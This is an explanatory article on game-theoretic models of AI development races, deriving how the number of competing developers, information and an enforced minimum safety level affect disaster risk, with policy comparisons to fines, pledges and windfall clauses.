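# Game-theoretic AI race models with an enforced minimum safety level

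## The parts of a race model and what a minimum safety level changes

An AI race model uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to describe developers competing to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Each developer can move faster by taking less care over safety, but less care makes a catastrophe more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a compact model of this kind, and much of the later work reuses its parts. Many race models predict that more competitors mean more danger. Whether this still holds when a law requires every developer to meet a minimum level of safety depends on the details of the model.

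Race models assume that competition strains safety spending, a premise that also has support outside theory. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in the *International AI Safety Report* that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. For example, a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. The report also describes a similar pressure between countries. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, since legal liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can encourage firms and countries to be careful. Race models mostly leave out these forces and are meant for studying what happens where the pressure to hurry dominates.

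### The working parts

The players are n developers, which may be companies, research teams or countries. The prize goes to whoever finishes first. Armstrong and colleagues give a safe win the value 1 and a disaster the value 0. A developer that loses to a rival whose AI turns out safe gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a developer does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

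Each developer then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety), and a higher level slows it down. In the 2013 model, each developer also has a random capability c between 0 and an upper limit μ, the capability spread. The developer's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Raising s from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore lowers the score by 0.3. If capabilities range up to 10, that difference hardly matters, and capability usually decides the race. If they range only up to 0.2, a developer whose safety level is 0.3 below a rival's will outscore that rival whatever their capabilities.

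Other modelers treat the trade-off between speed and safety as a budget. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety.

Another rule converts these choices into a probability of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety level, s, matters, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. They reason that a developer whose dangerous AI arrived first would have won, so even a reckless loser does no harm. This is a strong assumption. If every developer can cause a catastrophe by itself, each additional developer is another source of danger, even when nobody lowers their safety standards.

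Finally, the modeler has to decide whether developers know everyone's capability, only their own, or no one's. Armstrong and colleagues analyzed all three cases and found, to their surprise, that the danger is lowest when developers don't know even their own capability. In a longer race, developers may also see who is ahead. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded both to their position and to what their opponent had done.

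### Two developers who both cut safety

Suppose that two equally skilled developers, Alpha and Beta, can each be careful (s = 0.9) or hasty (s = 0.6). A hasty developer always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Let e = 1, so that losing is worth nothing. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to show the problem. The table gives each developer's expected payoff and the risk of disaster.

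| | Beta is careful | Beta is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha is careful | 0.45 each; risk 10% | Alpha 0, Beta 0.60; risk 40% |
| Alpha is hasty | Alpha 0.60, Beta 0; risk 40% | 0.30 each; risk 40% |

If Beta is careful, Alpha can expect 0.45 by being careful too (a 0.5 chance of winning times a 0.9 chance that its AI is safe), but 0.60 by being hasty, because it then wins for certain and its AI has a 0.6 chance of being safe. If Beta is hasty, Alpha can expect nothing by being careful and 0.30 by being hasty. Alpha therefore does better by being hasty whatever Beta does. The same is true for Beta, so both cut safety and get 0.30, although each would prefer the 0.45 they would get if both were careful.

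Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own. Neither Alpha nor Beta gains by changing alone, so the outcome is an equilibrium even though both would gain by changing together. In race models, "disaster risk" means the probability of catastrophe once the developers have settled into such an equilibrium.

The outcome is worse if Alpha and Beta can choose any safety level. If both are at 0.6, Alpha can drop to 0.59 and win for certain, which raises its expected payoff from 0.30 to 0.59. Beta then drops to 0.58. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar ratchet, in which each team slightly reduces its precautions in response to the others. Here the reductions continue until s = 0, so the only equilibrium has no precautions. They report the same result for their own model when capability hardly matters.

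Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that, above a certain number of firms, the firms in their model keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, a coauthor, told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

### What counts as a floor

A minimum safety level, or floor, f, is the lowest safety level that any developer may choose. Setting f = 0.7 removes every choice below 0.7. Alpha and Beta still undercut each other, but they stop at 0.7. Disaster risk is 30% instead of 100%, and each developer's expected payoff is 0.35 instead of zero, so both benefit from a rule that limits their options. In the UChicago Harris account, Bueno de Mesquita drew the corresponding political lesson that firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve them of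 the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Unlike a floor, a fine leaves every choice open but lowers the payoff from haste. With the payoffs in the table, a fine of 0.10 changes nothing, because haste against a careful rival still brings 0.50, more than the 0.45 from mutual care. A fine of 0.35 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine between these can leave two equilibria. At 0.20, mutual care is an equilibrium because haste against a careful rival now brings only 0.40. Mutual haste is also an equilibrium, because it brings each developer 0.10 and switching to care would bring nothing. Which one the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other, whereas a floor at 0.9 would leave only one possible outcome.

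A subsidy for careful developers has the same thresholds as the fine, but the public pays for it. A tax may have no effect, depending on what the government taxes. Taking a fifth of the winner's prize shrinks the payoffs of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30 in the same proportion, so rushing still gives the higher payoff. To have an effect here, the tax would have to fall on corner-cutting itself, which would make it equivalent to a fine.

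Voluntary pledges change neither the choices nor the payoffs. Alpha and Beta can promise each other to be careful, but each still gains 0.15 by breaking its promise while the other keeps it. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary safety commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Before the accord, Bengio and colleagues noted that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures and that evidence on their long-term effectiveness was limited.

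Pledges can still matter if a company can bind itself to them, because that changes what its rivals want to do. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals respond to a credible commitment to slower, safer development by slowing down themselves. There is a similar but smaller effect with Alpha and Beta. If Alpha could bind itself to a safety level of 0.9, Beta would need to drop only to 0.89 to win, and disaster risk would be 11%. But Alpha would then lose every time, so in this example it has no reason to make the commitment.

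Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed something much closer to a floor in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He called for outside testing of every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of research that could speed up those dangers. The government could "block or deter" the deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks. An outright block acts as a floor, while deterrence through penalties would be closer to a fine. The proposal is narrower than the floor f in a race model, since it exempts smaller models and applies mainly at release. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) distinguished what one company can do alone (Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access) from common safety standards, which need the whole industry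 and, for some kinds of coordination, government support. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was also asking for legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. Unlike a safety floor, such limits directly restrict speed, the other side of the trade-off.

A floor is binding if it lies above what at least some developers would have chosen without it. Whether a floor binds can depend on the number of developers, n. Suppose that three rivals would each settle at s = 0.8. A floor of 0.7 has no effect on them, but it binds if three more developers join and the added pressure would take everyone down to 0.6. In the simplest models, "enforced" means that no developer can go below f at all. Actual enforcement relies on inspectors who can miss violations and penalties that a developer may decide to risk, which makes the floor something like a fine.

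### Disaster risk as a curve

A race model can show how disaster risk changes with the number of competitors. The risk starts low because, with no rival, Alpha would compare 0.9 with 0.6 and be careful. Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams raise the risk in most, but not all, of the situations they studied. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of doom.

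Governments may move along this curve for reasons unrelated to safety. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reported in December that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic were investigating monopoly risks in key parts of the AI industry. One possible remedy is structural separation, which stops a company from owning several stages of a supply chain. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* gives examples such as keeping cloud computing companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Separation need not increase n. If a cloud company sells its model laboratory, the laboratory becomes an independent developer, but if the company closes it, there is one fewer competitor. Splitting one model developer into two rivals does add a competitor, which increases the risk to the public if the race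 models are right.

A floor seems like the natural remedy because it allows the number of developers to grow but prevents them from competing by cutting safety below f. Whether it works depends on how it changes the curve, and there are four basic possibilities. The percentages below are made up.

| Disaster risk with | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers | 8 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
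| No floor | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| A floor that lowers the curve | 10% | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| A floor that flattens it | 20% | 22% | 24% | 25% |
| A floor that caps it | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A floor that leaves it alone | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |

A floor that lowers the curve makes every race safer, but going from three developers to five still adds ten percentage points of risk, as it did before. A floor that flattens the curve reduces the risk each additional developer adds. If additional developers add none, the risk is flat in n. The capped row shows what a floor of 0.7 could produce where only the winner's safety counts. Risk cannot exceed 30%, so the curve is unchanged until competition would have pushed safety below 0.7, and is flat in n after that. A floor can also leave the whole curve unchanged, either because it is too low to bind or because developers offset it by complying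 and then adding back the same amount of risk in something the rule does not cover, such as speed.

Suppose a government splits up companies, so that three developers become five, and introduces a floor at the same time. Risk was 30% before and is still 30% afterwards, whether the floor lowers the risk curve or caps it. The two cases differ only when more developers enter. With eight developers, risk is 35% if the floor lowers the curve and still 30% if the floor caps it.

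A comparison at a single value of n therefore cannot settle the matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three frontier companies race at full speed for 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the probability falls to about 40%. Capping a company's risk is equivalent to setting a minimum safety level, since allowing at most 30% risk means requiring s of at least 0.7. The scenario's percentages are its creators' judgments, not estimates from data. Even if they are accurate, a fall from 75% to 40% with three companies could reflect a lowered curve, a flattened one or a capped one, and telling them apart requires solving a model for several values of n.

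## Why more teams raise the risk in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model can be solved by hand for any number of teams. Each team's capability, c, is drawn uniformly from 0 to μ. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, where s is its safety level. If the winner succeeds safely, each losing team receives a payoff of 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

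If all teams follow the same rule for choosing s and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, that team becomes a little more likely to win, but its AI becomes a little more dangerous if it does win. Every team will want to cut safety if the benefit outweighs the harm, and to add safety if the harm outweighs the benefit. In equilibrium the two are equal. The rule depends on what the teams know about capabilities.

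### No team knows any capability

If teams don't know even their own capability, they have no basis for choosing differently, so all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

A cut of ε changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length μ, so the chance of such a near miss is ε/μ, wherever the best rival happens to be. Winning brings s in expectation and losing to an equally careful rival brings (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win is worth es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the extra danger matters to the team only if it was going to win anyway. Setting the two equal gives

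s = μ/(en),

or total safety (s = 1) if μ is at least en. Disaster risk is 1 − μ/(en), or zero in the case of total safety.

This derivation also shows why more teams raise the risk. The gain from cutting safety does not depend on the number of teams, n, but the expected loss shrinks as n grows. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, so a team that wins one race in ten has less reason to be careful than one that wins half the time.

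Armstrong and colleagues argued that the real situation was close to total ignorance, because research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. This was more plausible in 2013, before developers sold products whose performance anyone could compare.

### Each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its capability, x, can choose its safety accordingly, so the equilibrium is now a rule s(x). More capable teams must end up with higher scores, since otherwise a team would gain by destroying some of its own capability. The most capable team therefore wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all its rivals are less capable.

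Cutting safety by ε takes the team past rivals that are slightly more capable. A team's score rises by 1 − s′(x) for each extra unit of capability, where s′(x) is the slope of the rule, so a gain of ε in score does the work of ε/(1 − s′(x)) extra units of capability. The chance of winning rises by that amount times (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/μⁿ⁻¹, and each extra win is again worth es. The cost is ε times the existing chance of winning. With the common factors cancelled, gain and cost are equal when

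e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A rule that makes safety proportional to capability, s(x) = kx, satisfies this if k = 1/(en − e + 1). Hence

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble and strong teams can afford to be careful. The denominator grows with n, so a team of given capability takes more risk when it has more rivals.

The highest capability among n teams averages nμ/(n + 1). If μ is below en − e + 1, no team reaches total safety, and the disaster risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). For larger μ, the risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ).

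### Every team knows every capability

With public information only the two strongest teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. If the leader chooses s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ, so challenging is worth just under s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up gives up the challenge once (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means once s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore picks the highest safety level that does not invite a challenge:

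s = Δ/e,

or 1 if its lead is at least e. At full enmity a leader with an advantage of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

Adding teams narrows the average gap between the two most capable, which is μ/(n + 1). When μ is below e, disaster risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). When μ is larger, some leaders are far enough ahead to reach total safety with capability to spare, which adds the term (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) to the formula.

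With e = 1 and μ = 1, going from no precautions to total safety costs as much score as the entire range of capability. The three formulas then give these risks:

| Disaster risk (e = 1, μ = 1) | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| Private information | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.909 |
| Public information | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.909 |

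Risk rises with n in every row, but by less with each added team. In the no-information case, a third team adds 17 percentage points, while the sixth through tenth teams together add 10. Information makes a large difference to risk with two teams but almost none with ten. The private and public rows are identical because at full enmity (e = 1) the two formulas agree for every μ up to 1. They differ when capability counts for more (μ > 1) or enmity is lower.

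### When more teams lower the risk

The pattern in the table changes when capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, a team that gives up all its precautions gains an advantage equal to only a quarter of the capability range.

| Disaster risk (e = 0.5, μ = 4) | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams | 5 teams | 6 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
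| Private information | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.339 |
| Public information | 0.120 | 0.172 | 0.221 | 0.265 | 0.306 | 0.440 |

With private information, five teams are slightly safer than two. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only teams of low capability take risks in this case, and that a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. Their explanation is correct but omits that the capability below which teams take risks, en − e + 1, rises with n, and this second effect eventually outweighs the first.

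With two teams the threshold is 1.5. The winner is below it only if both teams are, which has a probability of (1.5/4)², or 14%. A winner below the threshold falls short of total safety by 1/(n + 1) on average. For two teams that is a third, so the total risk is a third of 14%, the 4.7% shown in the table. With three teams the threshold is 2, the chance that the winner is below it is 12.5%, and the average shortfall is a quarter, so the total risk is 3.1%. With five teams the threshold is 3, and the winner takes some risk in 24% of races, more often than with two teams. Total risk is still slightly lower than with two teams, but only because the average shortfall has dropped to a sixth. Beyond five teams the rising threshold has the larger effect, and at ten teams the risk is seven times what it was with two.

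The exception is therefore temporary and mostly occurs in races that are already fairly safe. At e = 0.5, a third team lowers the risk only if μ is above about 2.7, where the risk with two teams is roughly 10%. At e = 1, μ has to be above 5. The 2013 report says that more teams certainly raise the risk when capability counts for little, but its own private-information formula gives an exception at very low enmity. With e = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, a third team reduces the risk from 69.7% to 68.8%, a difference that hardly matters in practice.

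The larger exception may not justify a government breaking up a developer. Armstrong and colleagues thought that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot each other's capabilities. In the second table, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0% if capabilities stay private, but the risk with five teams is 26.5% if the former colleagues know each other's capabilities.

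### Does information raise the risk?

In both tables, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not knowing something true. Ignorance helps because a team has no special reason to take extra risks if it doesn't know that it is weak or that a rival is close.

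Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on e and μ. With two teams and e = 0.5, private information is more dangerous up to a μ of about 1.7, and public information is more dangerous above that. As μ grows further, the risk under private information falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ, because a reckless team can win only if every team is weak. The risk under public information falls only in proportion to 1/μ, because one close rival is enough to make the leader cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams share knowledge where capability and enmity are low and keep it secret where either is high, though they acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

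Part of this holds in later work. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the payoffs and the evenly spread capabilities but adds luck. Two states compete, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which any lead guarantees a win.

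Luck changes the comparison between private and public information. In a simulation with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information was safer than private information at a decisiveness below 6 and riskier above it. States that know each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Luck weakens the second reaction because a small lead no longer decides the race. The disadvantage of public information at high decisiveness is also less significant than it sounds, since the 2013 formulas, which exclude luck, put both risks at 49.5% at these settings. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirmed that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private information.

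Four historical cases illustrate the theory. In 1957, for example, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production. The United States could not check the claim, believed it was behind, and built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. The Soviet Union also launched Sputnik openly in 1957, when the two countries were close in capability, and the launch set off the space race. These cases are useful illustrations but weak evidence, because there is only one for each combination of information and capability gap, and most show how hard a country raced rather than how much safety it gave up.

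A more basic objection is that teams in the 2013 model choose once and simultaneously, so none can respond to what a rival does. As Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, such a model cannot address how firms observe or coordinate with each other. In their model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and the danger grows with the more advanced firm's level. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the risk eventually outweighs the profit from going further, both stop by a definite point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

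Transparency does not always help, even here. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Still faster detection restores that equilibrium.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety. The firms may tacitly agree to keep pace with safety research, each threatening to race if the other does. If models stay hidden inside the firm for a year before release, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that breaks the arrangement gains half a year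 of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. At intermediate risk, the arrangement therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. It fails at low risk and holds at high risk, whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh see this as a reason for firms to let outside evaluators track their internal models.

The 2013 and 2026 results concern different kinds of information, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 2013 finding is about capability, which teams cannot change. The 2026 papers are about conduct, and a firm that can see a rival's conduct can reward restraint. But an evaluator's report on an unreleased model would show a rival both that the developer is keeping to the agreed pace and exactly how close the race is. None of these models combines the two effects, so the claim that information raises risk holds for races in which teams have no chance to respond to each other,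 and it probably shouldn't guide disclosure policy for other races.

### Making the prize worth less to win

In the no-information formula, n appears only in the product en, so doubling the number of teams while halving the enmity would leave safety unchanged. Reducing enmity is therefore a substitute for limiting the number of teams, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommended trust-building, shared technology and joint projects.

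A windfall clause, which is a contractual commitment, would affect firms' choices in the same way as a fall in e. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI developers commit to donating a large part of any extremely large future profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this idea to the public-information version of the 2013 model. If the winner has to give away much of the prize, a firm gives up less by losing the race.

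For example, take enmity e = 0.5 and a leader whose advantage is 0.2. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. Now suppose a clause commits all firms to donate half the prize to causes, and they value donated money at 60% of money they keep. Effective enmity drops to about 0.31, and the leader's safety level rises to 0.64. The prize is then worth only 0.8 to the leader, but its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.8 × 0.64, or about 0.51.

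If the firms pledge the entire prize, effective enmity is zero and the leader chooses total safety, so disaster risk does not change with the number of firms. Firms also have more reason to accept such a pledge as the field grows, because the race they would otherwise face is worse. With e = 0.5 and μ = 2, the formulas of Bova and colleagues imply that two firms would agree to give everything away if they valued donated money at least 58% as much as money they kept, while ten firms would agree at 19%.

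Getting every firm to sign and then to pay is difficult. In the version that Bova and colleagues analyze, the clause takes effect only if every competitor has joined, so a larger field has more firms that might block it by refusing. They also repeat O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

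In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues made the model's practical lessons conditional on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis". Several of the model's simplifications affect the size of the risk, and some affect how quickly it grows with the number of teams.

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, which makes races look more dangerous than they would if luck also affected the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that, with no information or private information, risk rises with decisiveness (how strongly scores determine the winner) wherever there is any risk at all. When luck matters more, a small cut in safety improves a team's odds of winning less, so the team has less reason to make it.

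Counting only the winner's safety lowers the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of both states' levels. With no information, e = 1, μ = 1 and no luck, giving the loser's safety the same weight as the winner's halves each state's safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk from 50% to 75%. Each state takes less care because, if it wins, it gets only half the benefit of its own caution. This version still models a single disaster with a shared cause, not a separate danger from each developer.

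The model also assumes that each added unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. In practice, the first precautions may slow a team only a little and the last ones a lot. If the score is c − s² instead of c − s, full safety lowers the score as much as before, but a modest level lowers it much less. With this change, the no-information calculation for e = 1 and μ = 1 still gives a risk that rises with the number of teams, from 50% for two to 68% for five and 78% for ten. With the original score, ten teams bring the risk to 90%.

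The result that a leader with a bigger advantage always chooses more safety may also not hold in other models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe, a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap lowers the risk at low enmity and raises it at high enmity. A hostile laggard may gamble because it is far behind. If so, extra teams could be dangerous even when they aren't close behind the leader.

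The 2013 model treats the number of teams, n, as fixed, although the danger could deter teams from entering. In the no-information case with e = 1 and μ = 1, a team's expected payoff is 1/n², which is 0.25 with two teams and 0.01 with ten. If entering the race reduced a team's payoff by 0.03, a fifth team would still enter but a sixth would not.

Adding a team also differs from splitting one, because a new team in the model brings its own capability and leaves the others' unchanged. Going from two teams to four this way raises the no-information risk from 50% to 75%. If the four teams are instead halves of the original two, each with half the capability, μ falls from 1 to 0.5 and the risk becomes 87.5%. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is closer to this second case, since its firms divide a fixed pool of resources. It also contradicts the 2013 model's result that a higher μ always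 makes the race safer, because extra resources for each firm can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical size.

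## The same model with a minimum safety level imposed

Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model has no legal minimum for safety, and there seems to be no published version that adds one. The formulas and percentages below are therefore new derivations from the model's equations, not their findings. The extensions by Emery-Xu and colleagues and by Bova and colleagues changed other things. Some other models do include a minimum. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) has a regulator announce one for the maker of a general technology and another for the specialist who adapts it, but the two firms work on the same product in turn and do not race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* imposes a safety share on racing labs, but its equations are different.

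Every team must now choose a safety level between the minimum, f, and 1, and no team can cheat. Capabilities, scores and payoffs are unchanged. Because only the winner's safety level counts, the risk of disaster cannot exceed 1 − f, regardless of the number of teams or what they know about each other. With a minimum of 0.2, for example, the risk is at most 80%. How far the risk falls below that limit depends on how teams respond to the rule.

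### No team knows any capability

Without a floor, all n teams choose a safety level of μ/(en). A floor f below this level changes nothing. If f is higher, every team would like to cut its safety but cannot, so they all choose f. Safety is therefore the larger of f and μ/(en), up to the usual maximum of 1.

No team at the floor can do better by being more careful on its own. If one team adds a small amount ε to its safety, it gains ε/n, because its AI is safer in the one race out of n that it wins. It loses ε × ef/μ, because it comes second in some races that it would have won narrowly. The loss is at least as large as the gain whenever f is at least μ/(en), which is exactly when the floor binds. Larger increases don't help either. With five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 and f = 0.2, a team at the floor has an expected payoff of 0.040. Raising its safety to 0.3 while the others stay at the floor would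 reduce that to 0.035, and raising it to 0.4 would reduce it to 0.026.

Risk stops rising once the number of teams, n, reaches μ/(ef), which is five in the example. With fewer than five teams the floor has no effect, and each added team raises the risk as much as it would without the floor. A regulator who introduced this floor in a race of three developers would see no change in behavior and might conclude that it was useless, although it would prevent all the extra danger from a sixth or seventh developer.

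With a higher floor, risk becomes flat at a smaller number of teams, and at f = 0.5 this happens with two. Lower enmity has the opposite effect, because friendlier teams are more careful by themselves and it takes more of them to drive safety down to f. For example, the windfall clause discussed earlier cut effective enmity from 0.5 to about 0.31. With μ = 1 and f = 0.2, risk would become flat at ten teams without the clause and at 16 with it. The clause still lowers the risk for every number of teams between three and 15, so adding the floor then reduces risk by less.

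### Each team knows only its own capability

Here the floor also affects teams it does not constrain. Without a floor, the safety rule s(x) for a team of capability x satisfies e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)), where the left side represents the temptation to cut safety and the right side what the team loses by doing so. With k = e(n − 1), this becomes ks = x(1 − s′).

Where neighboring weak teams all sit at the floor, safety does not vary with capability, so s′ is zero. Every team with capability x below kf still wants to cut safety further, so it stays at the floor.

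Above fk the original equation applies again, and its general solution is

s(x) = x/(1 + k) + C/xᵏ,

where C is a constant. In the 2013 model C has to be zero, because otherwise the second term would grow without limit for the weakest teams. With a floor, the formula is not needed for those teams, so C can take another value. Safety has to equal f at the point where the two groups meet, x = fk, and this gives

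s(x) = x/(1 + k) + (f/(1 + k)) × (fk/x)ᵏ,

again with a maximum of 1. The first term is the safety level the team would have chosen without a floor. The second is positive for every team, however capable, so the floor makes even the strongest teams more careful unless they had already chosen total safety. With two teams, e = 1 and f = 0.2, the choices are as follows.

| Capability of the team | Safety without a floor | Safety with a floor of 0.2 |
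|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Under the rule, the team with capability 0.3 chooses a safety level slightly above the legal minimum, even though it would have chosen 0.15, which is below the minimum, without the rule.

This spillover occurs because the rule slows the weak teams down. A team with capability 0.1 used to score 0.05 and now scores −0.10, so slightly stronger teams can give up some speed and still stay ahead of the rivals they used to beat. The rule also spreads the weak teams' scores further apart. Without the floor, a team that was 0.1 more capable scored only 0.05 more, because it used the other half of its advantage for safety. When both teams are at the floor, it scores the full 0.1 more, so a team just above them would overtake fewer rivals with any given cut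 in safety. Both changes give that team less reason to cut safety. It becomes more careful and slower, which reduces the pressure on the team above it. The effect fades with distance from the floor.

When there are few teams, most of the benefit comes from spillover, the floor's effect on teams already above it. With two teams (e = 1, μ = 1, f = 0.2), the floor reduces the risk by 3.7 percentage points, but it would reduce it by only 1.1 if it raised the teams below it and the others did not respond. The corresponding figures are 2.6 and 1.1 with three teams, and 3.8 and 3.3 with five. An impact assessment that counted only the developers below the proposed minimum would therefore leave out more than two-thirds of the effect with two teams, but very little of it with five.

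Once fk reaches μ, even the most capable team is at the minimum safety level, and no team is left to benefit from spillover. This happens at n = 1 + μ/(ef), which is one more team than with no information. In the example, risk stays constant with six or more teams.

### The same effect in consumer markets

In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, Ronnen (1991) found a similar spillover in ordinary markets where sellers compete on quality and price and pay more upfront to develop a better product. A minimum standard forces the low-quality sellers to improve, and the high-quality sellers raise their quality too, even though they would have met the standard anyway. Ronnen concluded that every consumer gains, and that the results favor minimum standards particularly for safety products, because using these products also benefits other people.

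The causes are nearly opposite, however. In Ronnen's market, the standard makes the weak sellers' products more like the strong sellers', which intensifies price competition, and the strong sellers improve their products to escape it. In the race, the minimum safety level slows weak rivals, so strong teams are under less pressure and take more care.

In the market version, the result depends on the number of firms and how they compete. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, describes a 1998 model by Scarpa with three firms instead of two. In that model, a standard leads the middle firm to raise its quality and the best firm to lower its own, since high quality has become less profitable. When Pezzino has the three firms compete over quantity sold instead of price, the best firm raises its quality, but only by 0.012 for each unit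 added to the standard, and the middle firm lowers its quality by almost as much. The race model has no such reversal, because the extra term in the formula is positive for any number of teams n. The response can also be sizable. With two teams and f = 0.2, a team with capability 1 raises its safety by a fifth of any small increase in the floor.

The models also differ in who gains from the rule. In Pezzino's summary of Ronnen's model, the high-quality firm loses profit because it has to spend more on quality. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild standard reduces total welfare when two firms compete over quantity, and Pezzino reports the same for three domestic firms. In the race, every team benefits. The minimum doesn't change who wins, since more capable teams still have higher scores. It only makes the winner's AI safer, and every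 team's payoff is proportional to that safety. A team with a capability of 1 should therefore welcome the rule even though its own safety level is already above the minimum. This result assumes that lost speed is the only drawback of safety.

### Every team knows every capability

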